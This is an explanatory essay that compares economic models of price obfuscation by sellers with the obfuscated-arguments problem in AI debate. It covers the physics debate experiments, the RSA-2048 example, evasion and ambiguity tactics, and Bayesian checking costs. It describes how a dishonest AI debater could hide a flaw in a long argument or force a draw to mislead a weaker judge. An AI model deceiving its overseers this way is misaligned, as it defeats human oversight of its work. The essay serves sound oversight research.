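# Economic models of obfuscation and the problem of obfuscated arguments in AI debate

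## Debate as a way of checking AI, and the economics of obfuscation

AI debate is a training and oversight method in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a weaker judge, who may be a person or a smaller AI model, decides who wins. It is meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not check unaided. In economics, obfuscation is a seller's deliberate action that makes a price or product harder to learn, understand or compare. In both settings, someone with little time has to judge a claim from someone who knows more and may benefit from confusion.

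Even if a bank publishes all its fees, including those for overdrafts, low balances, cash machines and wire transfers, a customer who wants to know the monthly cost of an account has to read the whole list, guess how often each fee will apply, and add everything up. If that takes an hour, comparing five banks takes five hours, and most people will not do it. *A search cost model of obfuscation* (Ellison and Wolitzky, 2012) uses banks as one of its examples. The bank chooses how complex its fee structure is, which determines how long the customer needs.

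Suppose an AI system argues in 200 steps that a new bridge design is safe. Step 137 is false and the other 199 are true. The argument is conjunctive, meaning that it fails if any step is false, so the AI system has not shown that the bridge is safe. At three minutes a step, an engineer needs ten hours to read the whole argument. An engineer who checks ten steps at random has a 5 percent chance of picking the false one, and will most likely be reassured.

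The bank's price list includes the fee, and the AI system's written argument includes the false step, so neither has withheld anything. But finding the fee or the false step takes more effort than most readers will make.

### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to find the false step without reading all 200. Two debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, after which a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each to win as often as possible. The rules don't assign either debater to lie, and both may defend the same answer. When they disagree, we can call the one who defends the correct answer the honest debater and the other the dishonest debater.

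The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie in a debate than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical matter. In their example, two debaters recommend holiday destinations. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge sees the line of argument that two strong opponents have picked out as important, rather than a full list of points for and against each place. Similarly, an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching one game and counting the score.

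Irving and colleagues also tried a toy version of debate with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. With six random pixels, it classified the digit correctly 59.4 percent of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater committed to their answers and then took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9 percent of the time.

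Long arguments also need recursion, in which the dispute narrows, round by round, to one sub-claim that the judge can check. For example, suppose Alice claims to know how many primes lie below a million. The judge cannot count them all, so Alice must also say how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her figure for the upper half by subtraction. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half, Bob chooses again, and after about twenty rounds they are arguing over a single number. The judge settles the dispute by testing whether that number is prime.

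The same procedure on the bridge argument takes eight rounds. Alice states what the argument has established by step 100, Bob says whether the mistake comes before or after that point, and they keep halving the remaining steps until only step 137 is left. The judge spends three minutes on the substance instead of ten hours.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows how little the judge has to read. In one of its protocols, Alice writes out every step of her argument and Bob points to one he says is wrong. If each step is an elementary logical operation on two inputs, the judge reads at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits for an argument of *s* steps: log₂(*s*) to identify the step Bob chose, one for the result Alice claimed there, and two for the inputs she used. For 200 steps, that is 11 bits, rounded up.

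A general theorem underlies this optimism. A judge who can only check finished answers quickly can supervise problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to verify once somebody supplies them. Irving and colleagues showed that with a debate and perfect play, the same judge can decide any problem in PSPACE. This class, which nearly all computer scientists believe is much larger than NP, contains the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE.

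All of this requires Bob to be able to find the mistake. The theorem and the 11-bit calculation both assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, identified that assumption as a limitation of the original framework and designed protocols in which an honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computation. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, note that those protocols cover only a limited class of problems. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes a difficulty that arises outside that class. Human debaters could often build an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument for a false conclusion with a flaw that neither side can locate.

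The judge can also fail. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave weaker AI judges a stronger model's answers to code and logic problems, with and without a critic that could agree or object. The critic improved the verdicts in three of five pairings of models. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of checking it. Five pairings is a small sample, and Elasky and colleagues present the pattern as a hypothesis. People may be better judges than weaker AI models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the result stated in its title.

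### The full-disclosure argument

Long before economists modelled obfuscation, they had an argument that sellers should not profit from withholding information from buyers. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that a seller who can prove the quality of a product will do so, because buyers assume the worst when a seller discloses nothing.

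Suppose a product comes in three equally likely qualities, worth $90, $60 and $30 to a buyer, and only the seller knows which one is for sale. The seller can prove the quality at no cost or say nothing, but cannot lie. If sellers of all three stayed silent, a buyer would pay the average, $60, so the seller with the $90 product does better by proving its quality. Buyers then infer that a silent seller has the $60 or $30 product and pay $45, so the seller with the $60 product proves its quality too. Only the seller with the $30 product would still stay silent, so buyers pay a silent seller $30.

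Grossman makes the same point with boxes of apples. If a seller labels a box as holding at least six apples, a thoughtful buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. This holds even though Grossman's seller is a monopolist who will never deal with the buyer again, and so seems ideally placed to mislead. The result therefore doesn't depend on good sellers competing to stand out from bad ones. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". He suggested that his "persuasion games", in which interested parties supply facts to a decision-maker, could also model courtroom battles, and he asked how well an adversary system informs the person who has to decide. People now ask a similar question about AI debate.

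The argument holds only if sellers' statements are honest or easy to verify afterwards, and disclosure takes almost no money or effort. The buyer must also know that the seller knows the quality, and must follow the chain of reasoning down from $90 to $30. Grossman gives an example where these conditions fail, in which a doctor who wanted to explain a contribution to the study of ulcers might first have to teach the patient four years' worth of medical school.

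Milgrom also analysed a buyer who can take in only *k* of the seller's *N* facts. In the equilibrium he found, the seller reports the *k* most flattering facts, and the buyer assumes that every missing fact is no better than the worst one reported. The buyer no longer learns everything, but is not exactly fooled. Each reported fact is still easy to read, because the seller can choose which facts to show but cannot make any of them harder to understand.

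Obfuscation models address cases where the full-disclosure argument fails. Ellison and Wolitzky open by remarking that anyone who has shopped for a mattress, or tried to compare the full sets of fees at several banks, will find it easy to doubt that the argument holds everywhere. The banks disclose their fees, so customers have no refusal to be suspicious of, but reading the fees takes an hour. The judge of the bridge argument is in much the same position. If Alice refused to state step 137, the judge could treat the refusal as an admission. But she states all 200 steps, so the judge cannot use the sceptical rule that works so well against a silent seller.

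### Equilibrium, bounded rationality and four views of obfuscation

Economists and debate theorists both predict behaviour by looking for an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no participant gains by deviating alone. In one equilibrium of the three-quality example, sellers disclose everything and buyers are suspicious of silence. Milgrom notes that his sales game has a useless equilibrium, in which the salesman reports nothing informative and the buyer ignores whatever the salesman reports. Milgrom excludes it by requiring the buyer to act on any report that bears on the purchase.

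Irving and colleagues hope that in every equilibrium of debate both sides try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. But *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) shows that in one model of competitive debate, the judge does no better at equilibrium than by ignoring the transcript. The paper explains this using the economics of "cheap talk", where messages are free to send and the sender wants to persuade rather than inform. Recursion gives some reason to hope for a better result because it ends at a step the judge can check, though someone has to steer the debate to the right step.

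Whether anybody can do that depends on what the participants are capable of. Bounded rationality is decision-making by people or machines with limited time, attention, memory or computing power, including those who rely on shortcuts because of such limits. Computer scientists usually express the limit as a cap on the number of computational steps, but economists can model it in other ways. In a 2006 model by Spiegler, which Ellison and Wolitzky summarise, consumers can evaluate a product on only one of its many dimensions, however much computing power they might have. The shoppers in Ellison and Wolitzky's own model are rational and don't have this limitation, but they value their time and stop searching when another price quote is not worth the effort.

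The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests and studies advanced AI, has asked whether this choice of assumption matters for debate. In *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of its research agenda, UK AISI notes that much alignment research models bounded rationality as a limit on computation. It asks whether other formalisations would suggest different equilibria in the debate game, and invites ideas from behavioural economics. It also cites Milgrom's work on disclosure and asks under what assumptions debate protocols fail when an AI system with its own objective chooses what to reveal. UK AISI put these questions to researchers in August 2025 in *Research Areas in Economic Theory and Game Theory*, alongside a fund of over £15 million for work on AI control and alignment.

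The question matters in practice because a remedy for one limit may do nothing about another. A warning about overdraft fees helps a customer who forgot that the fees exist, but a similar warning would not help a debater who already knows that one of the 200 steps is false and cannot work out which.

Obfuscation in markets and in AI debate can be compared using four explanations of why it works. The first is that checking takes time, so a rational buyer or judge stops before reaching the bad fee or the false step. The second is that some people never think about the hidden feature, and sellers profit from the oversight. The third is that offers are hard to compare. A buyer may understand each of two offers and still be unable to tell which is cheaper, because the sellers present their prices in different formats. The fourth, from computer science, is that some flaws cannot be found by anyone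 with feasible computing power, including the debater who made the argument.

Hardly anyone has compared these explanations. The cheap-talk analysis borrows from economics but does not deal with obfuscation. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, use game theory to study how a politician should pick a winner between two economists who can each select favourable examples, which is also a different problem. Grossman, Milgrom, and Ellison and Wolitzky wrote about sellers and buyers, and the parallels with AI debate below are mostly inferences from their models and similar ones, not claims the economists made.

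## Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

The halving procedure settles the bridge dispute in eight rounds because Bob can tell in each round which half of Alice's argument contains the false step. If he can't tell, he has to guess, and eight guesses will lead the judge to the false step, step 137, in about one debate out of 200. The evidence that this could be a common problem comes from debates between people.

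### The physics debates

In the second half of 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI studied how a layperson could get correct answers from experts who might be lying. *Writeup* describes debates in which two people who understood a physics question stood in for powerful AI systems, one of them honest throughout and the other defending a clearly worse answer. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90 percent of the time after spending at most ten minutes with the debate. They set this standard much higher than showing that judges do better with a debate than without one, because they thought the method needed to give honesty a clear, systematic advantage.

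The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that call for understanding more than calculation. In one, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the reader has to work out whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight in water and melts into that same weight.) The team looked for puzzles that attentive judges often got wrong, that debaters reliably got right, and that a simple argument couldn't settle.

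The first judges came from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and tended to rush. Debates still failed too often when the team brought in smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on each. For later rounds, Barnes and Christiano accepted only judges who correctly answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test and got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that they would reason well but still find the physics hard.

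Barnes encountered an early sign of the problem while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, the water would travel equally far from both, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But Bernoulli's principle, which states that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, seemed to imply that one pipe would squirt farther. The dishonest side could use this argument, and Barnes could not find the mistake for the honest side to point out, though she was fairly sure the argument was wrong.

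By December 2020, as far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. They published worked examples about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, each as a tree in which every claim depends on the claims below it. Nothing at the early branches indicates which side contains the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it except by checking every claim in the tree.

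These worked examples don't establish a success rate. Barnes told Filan (2021), who interviewed her for a podcast, that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that dishonest debaters can do this. The team had written a number of these arguments, reviewed them, and judged that a debater could get good at producing them with practice. A reader of Barnes and Christiano's article asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, and a reply posted under the article said that nobody had tested this systematically. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes added that the honest debaters may have used the wrong tactics and could perhaps have built sturdier arguments from independent lines of evidence.

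Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, draw a stronger conclusion from the same experiments. They note that obfuscation "emerged naturally" among the debaters, and they suspect that debates in some settings will tend towards it. The experiments support the claim that skilled people run into the problem without anyone planting it, but they provide little evidence of how often a trained AI system would succeed with obfuscation.

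Later experiments have not settled the matter. In the discussion under his article with Brown-Cohen, Irving described the follow-up work as too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, one of the larger recent studies with people, reports five experiments with 507 participants on scientific and technological discoveries. Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, still far below 90 percent. A before-and-after comparison cannot show whether hidden flaws account for the remaining errors.

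### Evasion, ambiguity and misdirection

Before the OpenAI team encountered obfuscated arguments, it saw several other dishonest tactics that are easy to confuse with them. In free-text debates, dishonest debaters pretended not to understand a question, answered it with another question, or kept repeating the most appealing part of their case. Some broke the problem down in a misleading way and then made only true claims within that framework.

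Ambiguous wording caused more trouble. In one debate about an iceberg with an air bubble, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice together with the air, or the ice alone. The ice alone does displace more water, but this doesn't make the water spill. The water would spill if the ice and air together displaced more, but they don't. The dishonest debater could defend whichever half of the argument was attacked by choosing the meaning that made that half true.

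In this case, the honest debater knows exactly what is wrong but has to explain it to a judge who doesn't know the subject, in the 250 characters that the rules allowed. The honest debater would win with unlimited time to explain, but extra time doesn't help against an obfuscated argument, because the honest debater can't find the flaw. Rule changes, such as letting debaters question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, seemed to deal with ambiguity and evasion. Barnes told Filan that obfuscated arguments belonged to a class of problems that no such change would fix.

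Obfuscated arguments can also appear in free-text debates, but Barnes and Christiano found it less obvious that these arguments helped the dishonest side there, because it already had many other ways to confuse the judge. The structured debates show the problem more clearly because their rules had removed most of those other ways.

### Few flaws, many steps

In Barnes and Christiano's account, both debaters know that the conclusion of an obfuscated argument is wrong. A few false steps are enough to make the argument invalid, but it has so many steps that no simple search is likely to find one. The honest debater's best reply is that each step has a small chance of being false, which is true but unlikely to persuade a judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that the opponent can do no better than guess at random which step is false.

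The number of false steps in an argument matters as much as its length. Li and colleagues imagine a claim that counts as true if most of the published papers on a subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice claims that 66 of them qualify. If her conclusion is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 are bad, and Bob has a 96 percent chance of catching one by checking ten at random. Now suppose Alice claims only 50. One bad paper is enough to cost her the majority, but ten random checks would find it only 20 percent of the time, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

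The bridge argument is as fragile as the bare majority, and four times as long. Say that an engineer judging the debate checks 20 of the 200 steps at random, which takes an hour at three minutes a step. If exactly one step is false, the chance of finding it is 20/200, or 10 percent. Suppose the engineer began by thinking it equally likely that the argument was honest or contained one hidden flaw, and all 20 steps turn out to be fine. An honest argument always passes this test, and the flawed one passes 90 percent of the time, so by Bayes' rule:

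P(honest | 20 clean checks) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.53

An hour of checking has raised the engineer's confidence in the conclusion from 50 percent to about 53 percent. To reach 90 percent, the engineer would have to check 178 steps without finding an error, which would take nearly nine of the ten hours needed to check the whole argument. If a false conclusion required ten false steps instead of one, the same 20 checks would find at least one of them about 66 percent of the time, and finding none would raise the engineer's confidence to 75 percent.

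This calculation is too favorable to the judge because it assumes that the engineer never misjudges a step. In one of the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano published, the largest disagreement over any final claim was whether its probability was about 100 percent or 96 percent. A judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably too much to expect. Suppose the engineer wrongly rejects one true step in every hundred. An honest argument would then fail the 20-step test 18 percent of the time, and the flawed one 26 percent of the time. A failed test would lower the engineer's confidence that the argument was honest only from 50 percent to 41 percent, so the engineer would learn little from either result.

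Splitting the argument in half doesn't help Bob find a flaw either, even when there are several. Each time he picks a half at random, he abandons about half of the remaining false steps. If there are eight, he has probably lost them all after a few rounds. Barnes and colleagues note that when a debate runs for many more rounds than that, the honest debater will probably never reach an error.

When a false answer rests on many relevant claims that neither debater can easily settle, neither may be able to find the flaw. The doubt about the answer is spread so thinly across the claims that each one looks likely to be true. This can happen without elaborate trickery. Brown-Cohen and Irving give the example of a programmer who submits a change that puts all the logic for some task into one giant function. The code is probably full of bugs, but a reviewer will struggle to find them, and most likely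 the programmer would too.

An expert can know that an answer is wrong without knowing where the argument for it fails, because experts often reach their conclusions by another route. Barnes ruled out the unequal pipes by thinking about energy, which gave her no clue about which step of the pressure argument to attack. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90 percent confident in an answer far more often than they can write out, in a reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson could verify step by step.

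### Honest arguments that look the same

Barnes and Christiano could see no way to tell obfuscated arguments from a certain class of honest ones, so a judge who distrusted every long argument that depends on all of its steps would also distrust some honest arguments. In one possible debate about the bridge, all 200 of Alice's steps are true, and a dishonest Bob insists that there must be a mistake somewhere, although he can't find it. In another, step 137 is false, and an honest Bob makes the same complaint. In both debates, the judge sees a complicated argument and two debaters who disagree about whether a flaw is unlikely enough for the argument to be trusted. Checking a step would rarely help the judge tell the debates apart, because the step is always true in the first and almost always true in the second.

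Length does not distinguish honest arguments from obfuscated ones. One of Barnes and Christiano's honest arguments contained about 30 claims when less than half of its tree had been written out. Another had more than 20 when only one branch had reached a claim simple enough to judge, and many of those claims could each have undermined the whole argument if wrong.

Another possible sign of obfuscation is a mismatch between a debater's argument and how they actually reached the answer, but an honest debater's argument may show the same mismatch. An honest debater who solved the puzzle with a trick or by instinct must either justify that step to the judge or give a longer argument that doesn't use it.

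Barnes and Christiano illustrate the symmetry with RSA-2048, the product of two very large primes that are easy to multiply but extremely hard to recover from the product. The debate is about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factor smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a primality test, which can show that a number is composite without finding its factors, and then proves in two steps that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number X and makes two claims, that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X.

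At least one of those claims is false, and the honest debater knows it. But X is chosen so that each claim seems equally likely to be the false one. A debater who could always tell whether there was a factor below X could factor the number by repeating the question about a thousand times with different values of X to find the smaller prime. The honest debater can only reply that one of the claims must be wrong. The dishonest debater likewise replies that some step in the proof that the primality test is reliable must be wrong, but that it is impossible to say which. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* extends the example by dividing the range into many intervals and having the dishonest debater claim that none of them contains a factor. At most two of those claims are false, and the honest debater has to check every interval to find them.

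Barnes and Christiano did not believe that this example would defeat debate. The two arguments look very different, and the honest debater might persuade the judge that mistakes in a proof about a primality test are much easier to find than the factors of a huge number. If so, the opponent's failure to find a mistake is good evidence that there isn't one. Barnes later explained in comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's article that debaters have mathematical concepts that let them quickly see whether a step in the proof is correct, but no similar concepts for locating the factors. The physics arguments worried her and Christiano more because the honest and dishonest versions were harder to tell apart. They also pointed to incorrect mathematical proofs that people believed for years.

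A judge could reject every argument that might be obfuscated. This would protect against a dishonest debater but would also mean rejecting true conclusions that have no simpler defence. Barnes stressed in the same discussion that she had always been concerned with how to tell honest arguments of this kind from dishonest ones, and had never denied that a judge could avoid being fooled by ignoring both. At least one newer protocol, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, is designed to reject fragile arguments because it cannot distinguish the true ones from the false.

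The opposite rule, under which an argument stands unless the opponent points out a flaw, lets the dishonest debater win. Declaring a draw is not much better, because it gives the debaters no reason to prefer honesty. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw, and Barnes told Filan that debate would be unusable if it kept ending in draws.

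### Whether a flaw should have been findable

The reservation about RSA-2048 suggests a more general way out for the honest debater. Suppose Alice's bridge argument is sound and Bob claims that it contains a mistake he can't locate. Alice could try to convince the judge that Bob would have found any mistake. If the judge accepts that Bob had an 80 percent chance of finding a mistake if one existed, his failure raises the judge's confidence in the argument from 50 to 83 percent, even if the judge hasn't checked any steps. An obfuscated argument should not gain confidence this way, because nobody could have expected Bob to find its flaw.

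Barnes and Christiano anticipated this, and made it a condition of the problem that the honest debater can't convince the judge this way. They give several possible reasons. The claim that the opponent would have found a flaw may be false, or the honest debater may not know whether it is true. Or the honest debater may know it is true but be unable to convey the reason in a debate, as with an intuition formed by seeing many examples.

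One reader of Barnes and Christiano's article proposed holding a separate debate about whether the argument was obfuscated. The reply, posted under the article, was that this was the obvious next step but that the same difficulty would probably return. An expert who has solved many physics problems may correctly sense that one approach will get messy and another will stay clean, but be unable to justify this to someone without that experience. The expert's suspicion of an argument therefore doesn't help if the judge can't see the reason for it.

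How much a judge can share that feeling depends on the subject. Barnes told Filan that she might notice that an argument looked fishy in a debate about mechanics, because arguments from energy are generally simpler than arguments from forces, but that she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like in a debate about quantum physics.

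## First view: obfuscation makes checking costly

A judge who cannot tell whether an argument looks suspicious can still check its steps one at a time, if there is enough time. Since the 1970s, economists have studied markets where learning a price takes time. Obfuscation works even on the rational buyers in their models, because sellers can influence when buyers stop searching.

### How a small search cost raises prices

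In *A Model of Price Adjustment* (1971), Peter Diamond showed that even a small search cost can move prices from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Search Frictions* (2010) explains the reasoning roughly as follows. Many sellers offer the same product, and every buyer will pay up to $100 for one unit. Once in a shop, a buyer must spend $1 worth of time to learn the price in another. If all the shops charge $20 and one raises its price to $20.50, its customers stay, because leaving would cost them $1 and save them 50 cents. The other shops can do the same, so $20 can't be an equilibrium price, and neither can any other price below $100. At $100, buyers have no reason to look further, because every other shop charges $100 too.

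Prices return to the competitive level only if the search cost is exactly zero. Adding more shops would not help the buyers, and neither would lowering the search cost to one cent.

This is hard to reconcile with real markets, where prices differ and some people compare them. *Oligopolistic Pricing with Sequential Consumer Search* (Stahl, 1989) adds a group of buyers who learn all prices for free, while everyone else pays a cost for each new quote. Prices then vary from shop to shop. As the share of buyers who search for free falls from all to none, prices rise smoothly from the cost of production to the monopoly price.

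Suppose, for example, that two sellers offer a product that costs nothing to make, and 300 buyers would each pay up to $100 for one unit. 100 of the buyers are costless searchers, who see both prices and take the lower one. The other 200 are costly searchers, and 100 of them happen to visit each seller first. A seller can charge a high price and sell only to its own 100 costly searchers, or charge less and try to sell to the costless searchers too. If a seller's price were predictable, its rival would undercut it by a cent, so in equilibrium both sellers draw their prices at random from a range.

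Call the top of that range *r*. A seller charging *r* never has the lower price, so it sells only to its 100 costly searchers and earns 100*r*. A seller charging a lower price *p* also wins the 100 costless searchers if the rival charges more than *p*. The chance of that is 1 − F(*p*), where F(*p*) is the probability that a seller's price is *p* or less. Sellers will randomise only if every price in the range earns them the same amount:

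100*p* + 100*p*(1 − F(*p*)) = 100*r*, which gives F(*p*) = 2 − *r*/*p*

Prices range from *r*/2 to *r* and average *r* ln 2, or about 0.69*r*. A costly searcher who has just seen the top price can therefore expect to save *r*(1 − ln 2), or about 0.31*r*, by visiting the other seller.

This possible saving holds prices down. If a second visit costs $10, a seller charging more than about $33 would lose its costly searchers, so *r* can't be higher than that. The average price is then about $23. Costless searchers, who get the lower of the two prices, pay about $20 on average.

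If a second visit cost $20 instead, all these prices would double, and so would profits. Sellers as a group therefore want searching to be expensive. But Ellison and Wolitzky point out that this doesn't explain much, because sellers who could agree to make shopping unpleasant might as well agree on a high price. They wanted to know why a single seller would obfuscate without such an agreement.

### Why one seller alone would obfuscate

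In Ellison and Wolitzky's main model, learning a seller's price takes some unavoidable time, such as the drive to the shop, plus any extra time the seller chooses to add. Adding time costs the seller nothing. Often the seller does it just by not doing something helpful, as when a bank doesn't post its full list of fees in a prominent place. Buyers correctly anticipate how long visits tend to take, but they can't observe how slow a particular seller is until they have been there, so a seller's speed doesn't affect whether they visit for the first time.

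The model also requires search costs to be convex, meaning that each extra hour of shopping is more unpleasant than the last. Ellison and Wolitzky find this realistic, because people who have less free time left value it more. The increase can be tiny, as long as a longer first visit makes a second visit more unpleasant.

In the example with two sellers, the top price was about $33, or more exactly $32.60. A buyer who sees this price is undecided between paying it and spending $10 to visit the rival. At $33, the expected saving from a second visit would be $10.40, and the buyer would leave. So the seller charges $33 and keeps the buyer waiting just long enough to raise the cost of a second visit above $10.40, and the buyer stays. The seller loses no sales to costless searchers, because it had no chance of winning them at the top of the price range. If costs are only very slightly convex,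 the seller may have to raise the price by less, but any increase is profitable.

Ellison and Wolitzky call this joint change in price and obfuscation a "double deviation". It is profitable whenever the top price is below $100, so no price below $100 can be the top of an equilibrium range. The range has to extend to the monopoly price, even if the unavoidable search costs are very small.

In the two-seller market, prices now run from $50 to $100 and average about $69 instead of $23. Each seller's profit rises from about $3,260 to $10,000. Even the costless searchers pay about $61 instead of $20. Each seller can now earn so much from its own costly searchers that it competes less hard for other buyers.

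Buyers who find searching costly also lose time. A buyer who has found a price of $100 will look further unless a second visit costs at least $31. A single seller's delays may add only a few cents to that cost, and most of it comes from the buyer's expectation that the other seller will be slow too. Ellison and Wolitzky note that even a transparent firm benefits from other firms' obfuscation, which stops its customers from comparing prices. A monopolist would have no reason to obfuscate, because its customers have no rival sellers to visit.

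Sellers can lengthen visits only so far, because buyers must still be willing to make the first one. A buyer who expects to pay $69 for something worth $100 will spend at most $31 worth of time on finding it. The first visit must therefore cost at most $31, and the second at least $31. If both cost the same, each would have to cost exactly $31, which is why the example needs convex costs. With these, the first visit could cost $29 and the second $34, for instance. Either way, a costly searcher gives up almost the full $100 in money and time, compared with about $33 before. Buyers do better in Ellison and Wolitzky's general model, where they purchase smaller quantities at higher prices and keep some of the benefit. If sellers make the first visit too long, the costly searchers stay at home, and competition for the remaining buyers drives prices down to cost.

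If obfuscation were free, as the model assumes, a seller would lose nothing by making a visit last forever, which is plainly unrealistic. Ellison and Wolitzky think the model leaves out the possibility that buyers walk out. For example, Bank of America could save money and lengthen waiting times by cutting its customer service staff to one person, but nobody would wait long enough to get through.

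They also studied obfuscation that costs the seller something. Mattress shops, for example, have manufacturers give the same mattress a different name in each shop. Sellers with the lowest prices then don't obfuscate, because their customers have no reason to leave, and a seller at the top of the price range obfuscates most. In between, obfuscation may not always rise with price, so a regulator can't assume that the more expensive of two sellers obfuscates more. If buyers purchase less as prices rise, the top price is also somewhat below the monopoly level.

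### Why cheaper search may not lower prices

Suppose the $10 visit takes an hour and buyers value their time at $10 an hour, or slightly more as the day goes on. To keep the top price at $100, a visit has to last about three hours, so each seller adds about two hours of delay. Then new technology cuts the unavoidable part of a visit to half an hour. Without obfuscation, this would halve the average price from about $23 to $11. With obfuscation, sellers keep visits at about three hours by adding two and a half hours of delay, and they charge the same prices as before.

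Ellison and Wolitzky proved this in general for free obfuscation. As long as buyers are willing to make a first visit, the distribution of prices does not depend on the unavoidable search cost. A lower search cost doesn't make buyers worse off, and it may allow outcomes in which they spend less time in total, but it doesn't lower the prices they pay. The abstract of their earlier working paper makes a weaker claim, that changes in search costs are "at least partially offset" by changes in obfuscation. Ellison and Wolitzky doubt that the offset is complete in real markets, where good obfuscation takes cleverness and probably money.

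Giving free search to more buyers lowers prices, but the remaining costly searchers gain little. If half the buyers in the example were costless searchers instead of a third, the average price would fall from $69 to $55. But costly searchers who found a price of $100 could then expect to save $45 by looking again, so a second visit would have to cost at least $45, instead of $31, to deter them. Costless searchers would benefit from the lower prices, while costly searchers would lose about as much in time as they saved in money.

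Cheaper search can even raise prices when nobody obfuscates. Stahl's costly searchers get their first quote for free, and *A Note on Costly Sequential Search and Oligopoly Pricing* examines what happens when they must pay for it too. Suppose each visit in the two-seller market costs these searchers $40. Some of them stay at home, so the sellers compete harder for the costless searchers, and the average price settles at $60, where a visit is just worth making. If the cost of a visit falls to $35, more costly searchers come, competition weakens, and the average price rises to $65.

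### When buyers are unsure how long searching takes

Obfuscation can also work without convex costs. Suppose a homeowner who wants a new kitchen doesn't know how long it takes to get a bid from a contractor. The first contractor takes three hours, of which two are necessary and one is padding. In equilibrium, the homeowner expects an hour of padding and correctly infers that a bid requires two hours. But if the contractor skipped the padding and finished in two hours, the homeowner would still subtract the usual hour, conclude that a bid requires only one, and expect a second bid to be quicker than it would be. The contractor therefore keeps padding to avoid encouraging the homeowner to shop around.

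Ellison and Wolitzky call this signal-jamming. Sellers have to pad enough to discourage a second search even when the necessary time is as short as possible, so they nearly always pad more than they need to. This can lower prices, because buyers facing both heavy padding and high prices would not search at all, but buyers still end up worse off. The top price may also stay below the monopoly level, because a customer who sees an unusually high price may blame the delay on that seller and expect others to be quicker.

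*Ordered search and equilibrium obfuscation* (Wilson, 2010) showed that a seller can profit from obfuscation even when buyers can see in advance how slow each seller is and could all go to the quicker one. In the model, two sellers decide how hard they will be to search, then set their prices once both decisions are public. If neither obfuscates and a visit takes no unavoidable time or effort, every buyer compares both prices and competition eliminates all profit, so one seller makes itself hard to search.

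With the same 300 buyers as before, a $19 cost of visiting the slow seller is enough to send all 200 costly searchers to the quick seller. The quick seller can charge them up to $100 and has little reason to cut its price to attract the 100 costless searchers, so the slow seller can win most of those without cutting its own price very far. By Wilson's formulas, the quick seller charges $94 on average and earns $20,000, while the slow seller charges $81 on average and earns about $6,700. The quick seller also profits from the obfuscation, so it has no reason to help customers find its rival.

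Wilson suggests this could explain why the insurer Direct Line left all the British price comparison sites and spent heavily on advertising the fact. In Wilson's model the obfuscating seller charges less, whereas Ellison and Wolitzky associate obfuscation with high prices. Wilson's result depends on sellers committing to search costs before setting prices. If they chose both at the same time, there would be an equilibrium without obfuscation, so the model suits a decision about where to locate a shop better than one about how to word a web page.

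### Memory chips on Pricewatch

The best-known evidence comes from a market where searching had just become very easy. In *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet*, Ellison and Ellison (2009) studied small online shops that sold computer parts through Pricewatch, a search engine that listed offers from cheapest to most expensive. They collected prices every hour from May 2000 to May 2001 for four types of memory module. One retailer also gave them sales and cost data for two of its websites, each of which sold low-, medium- and high-quality versions of every type.

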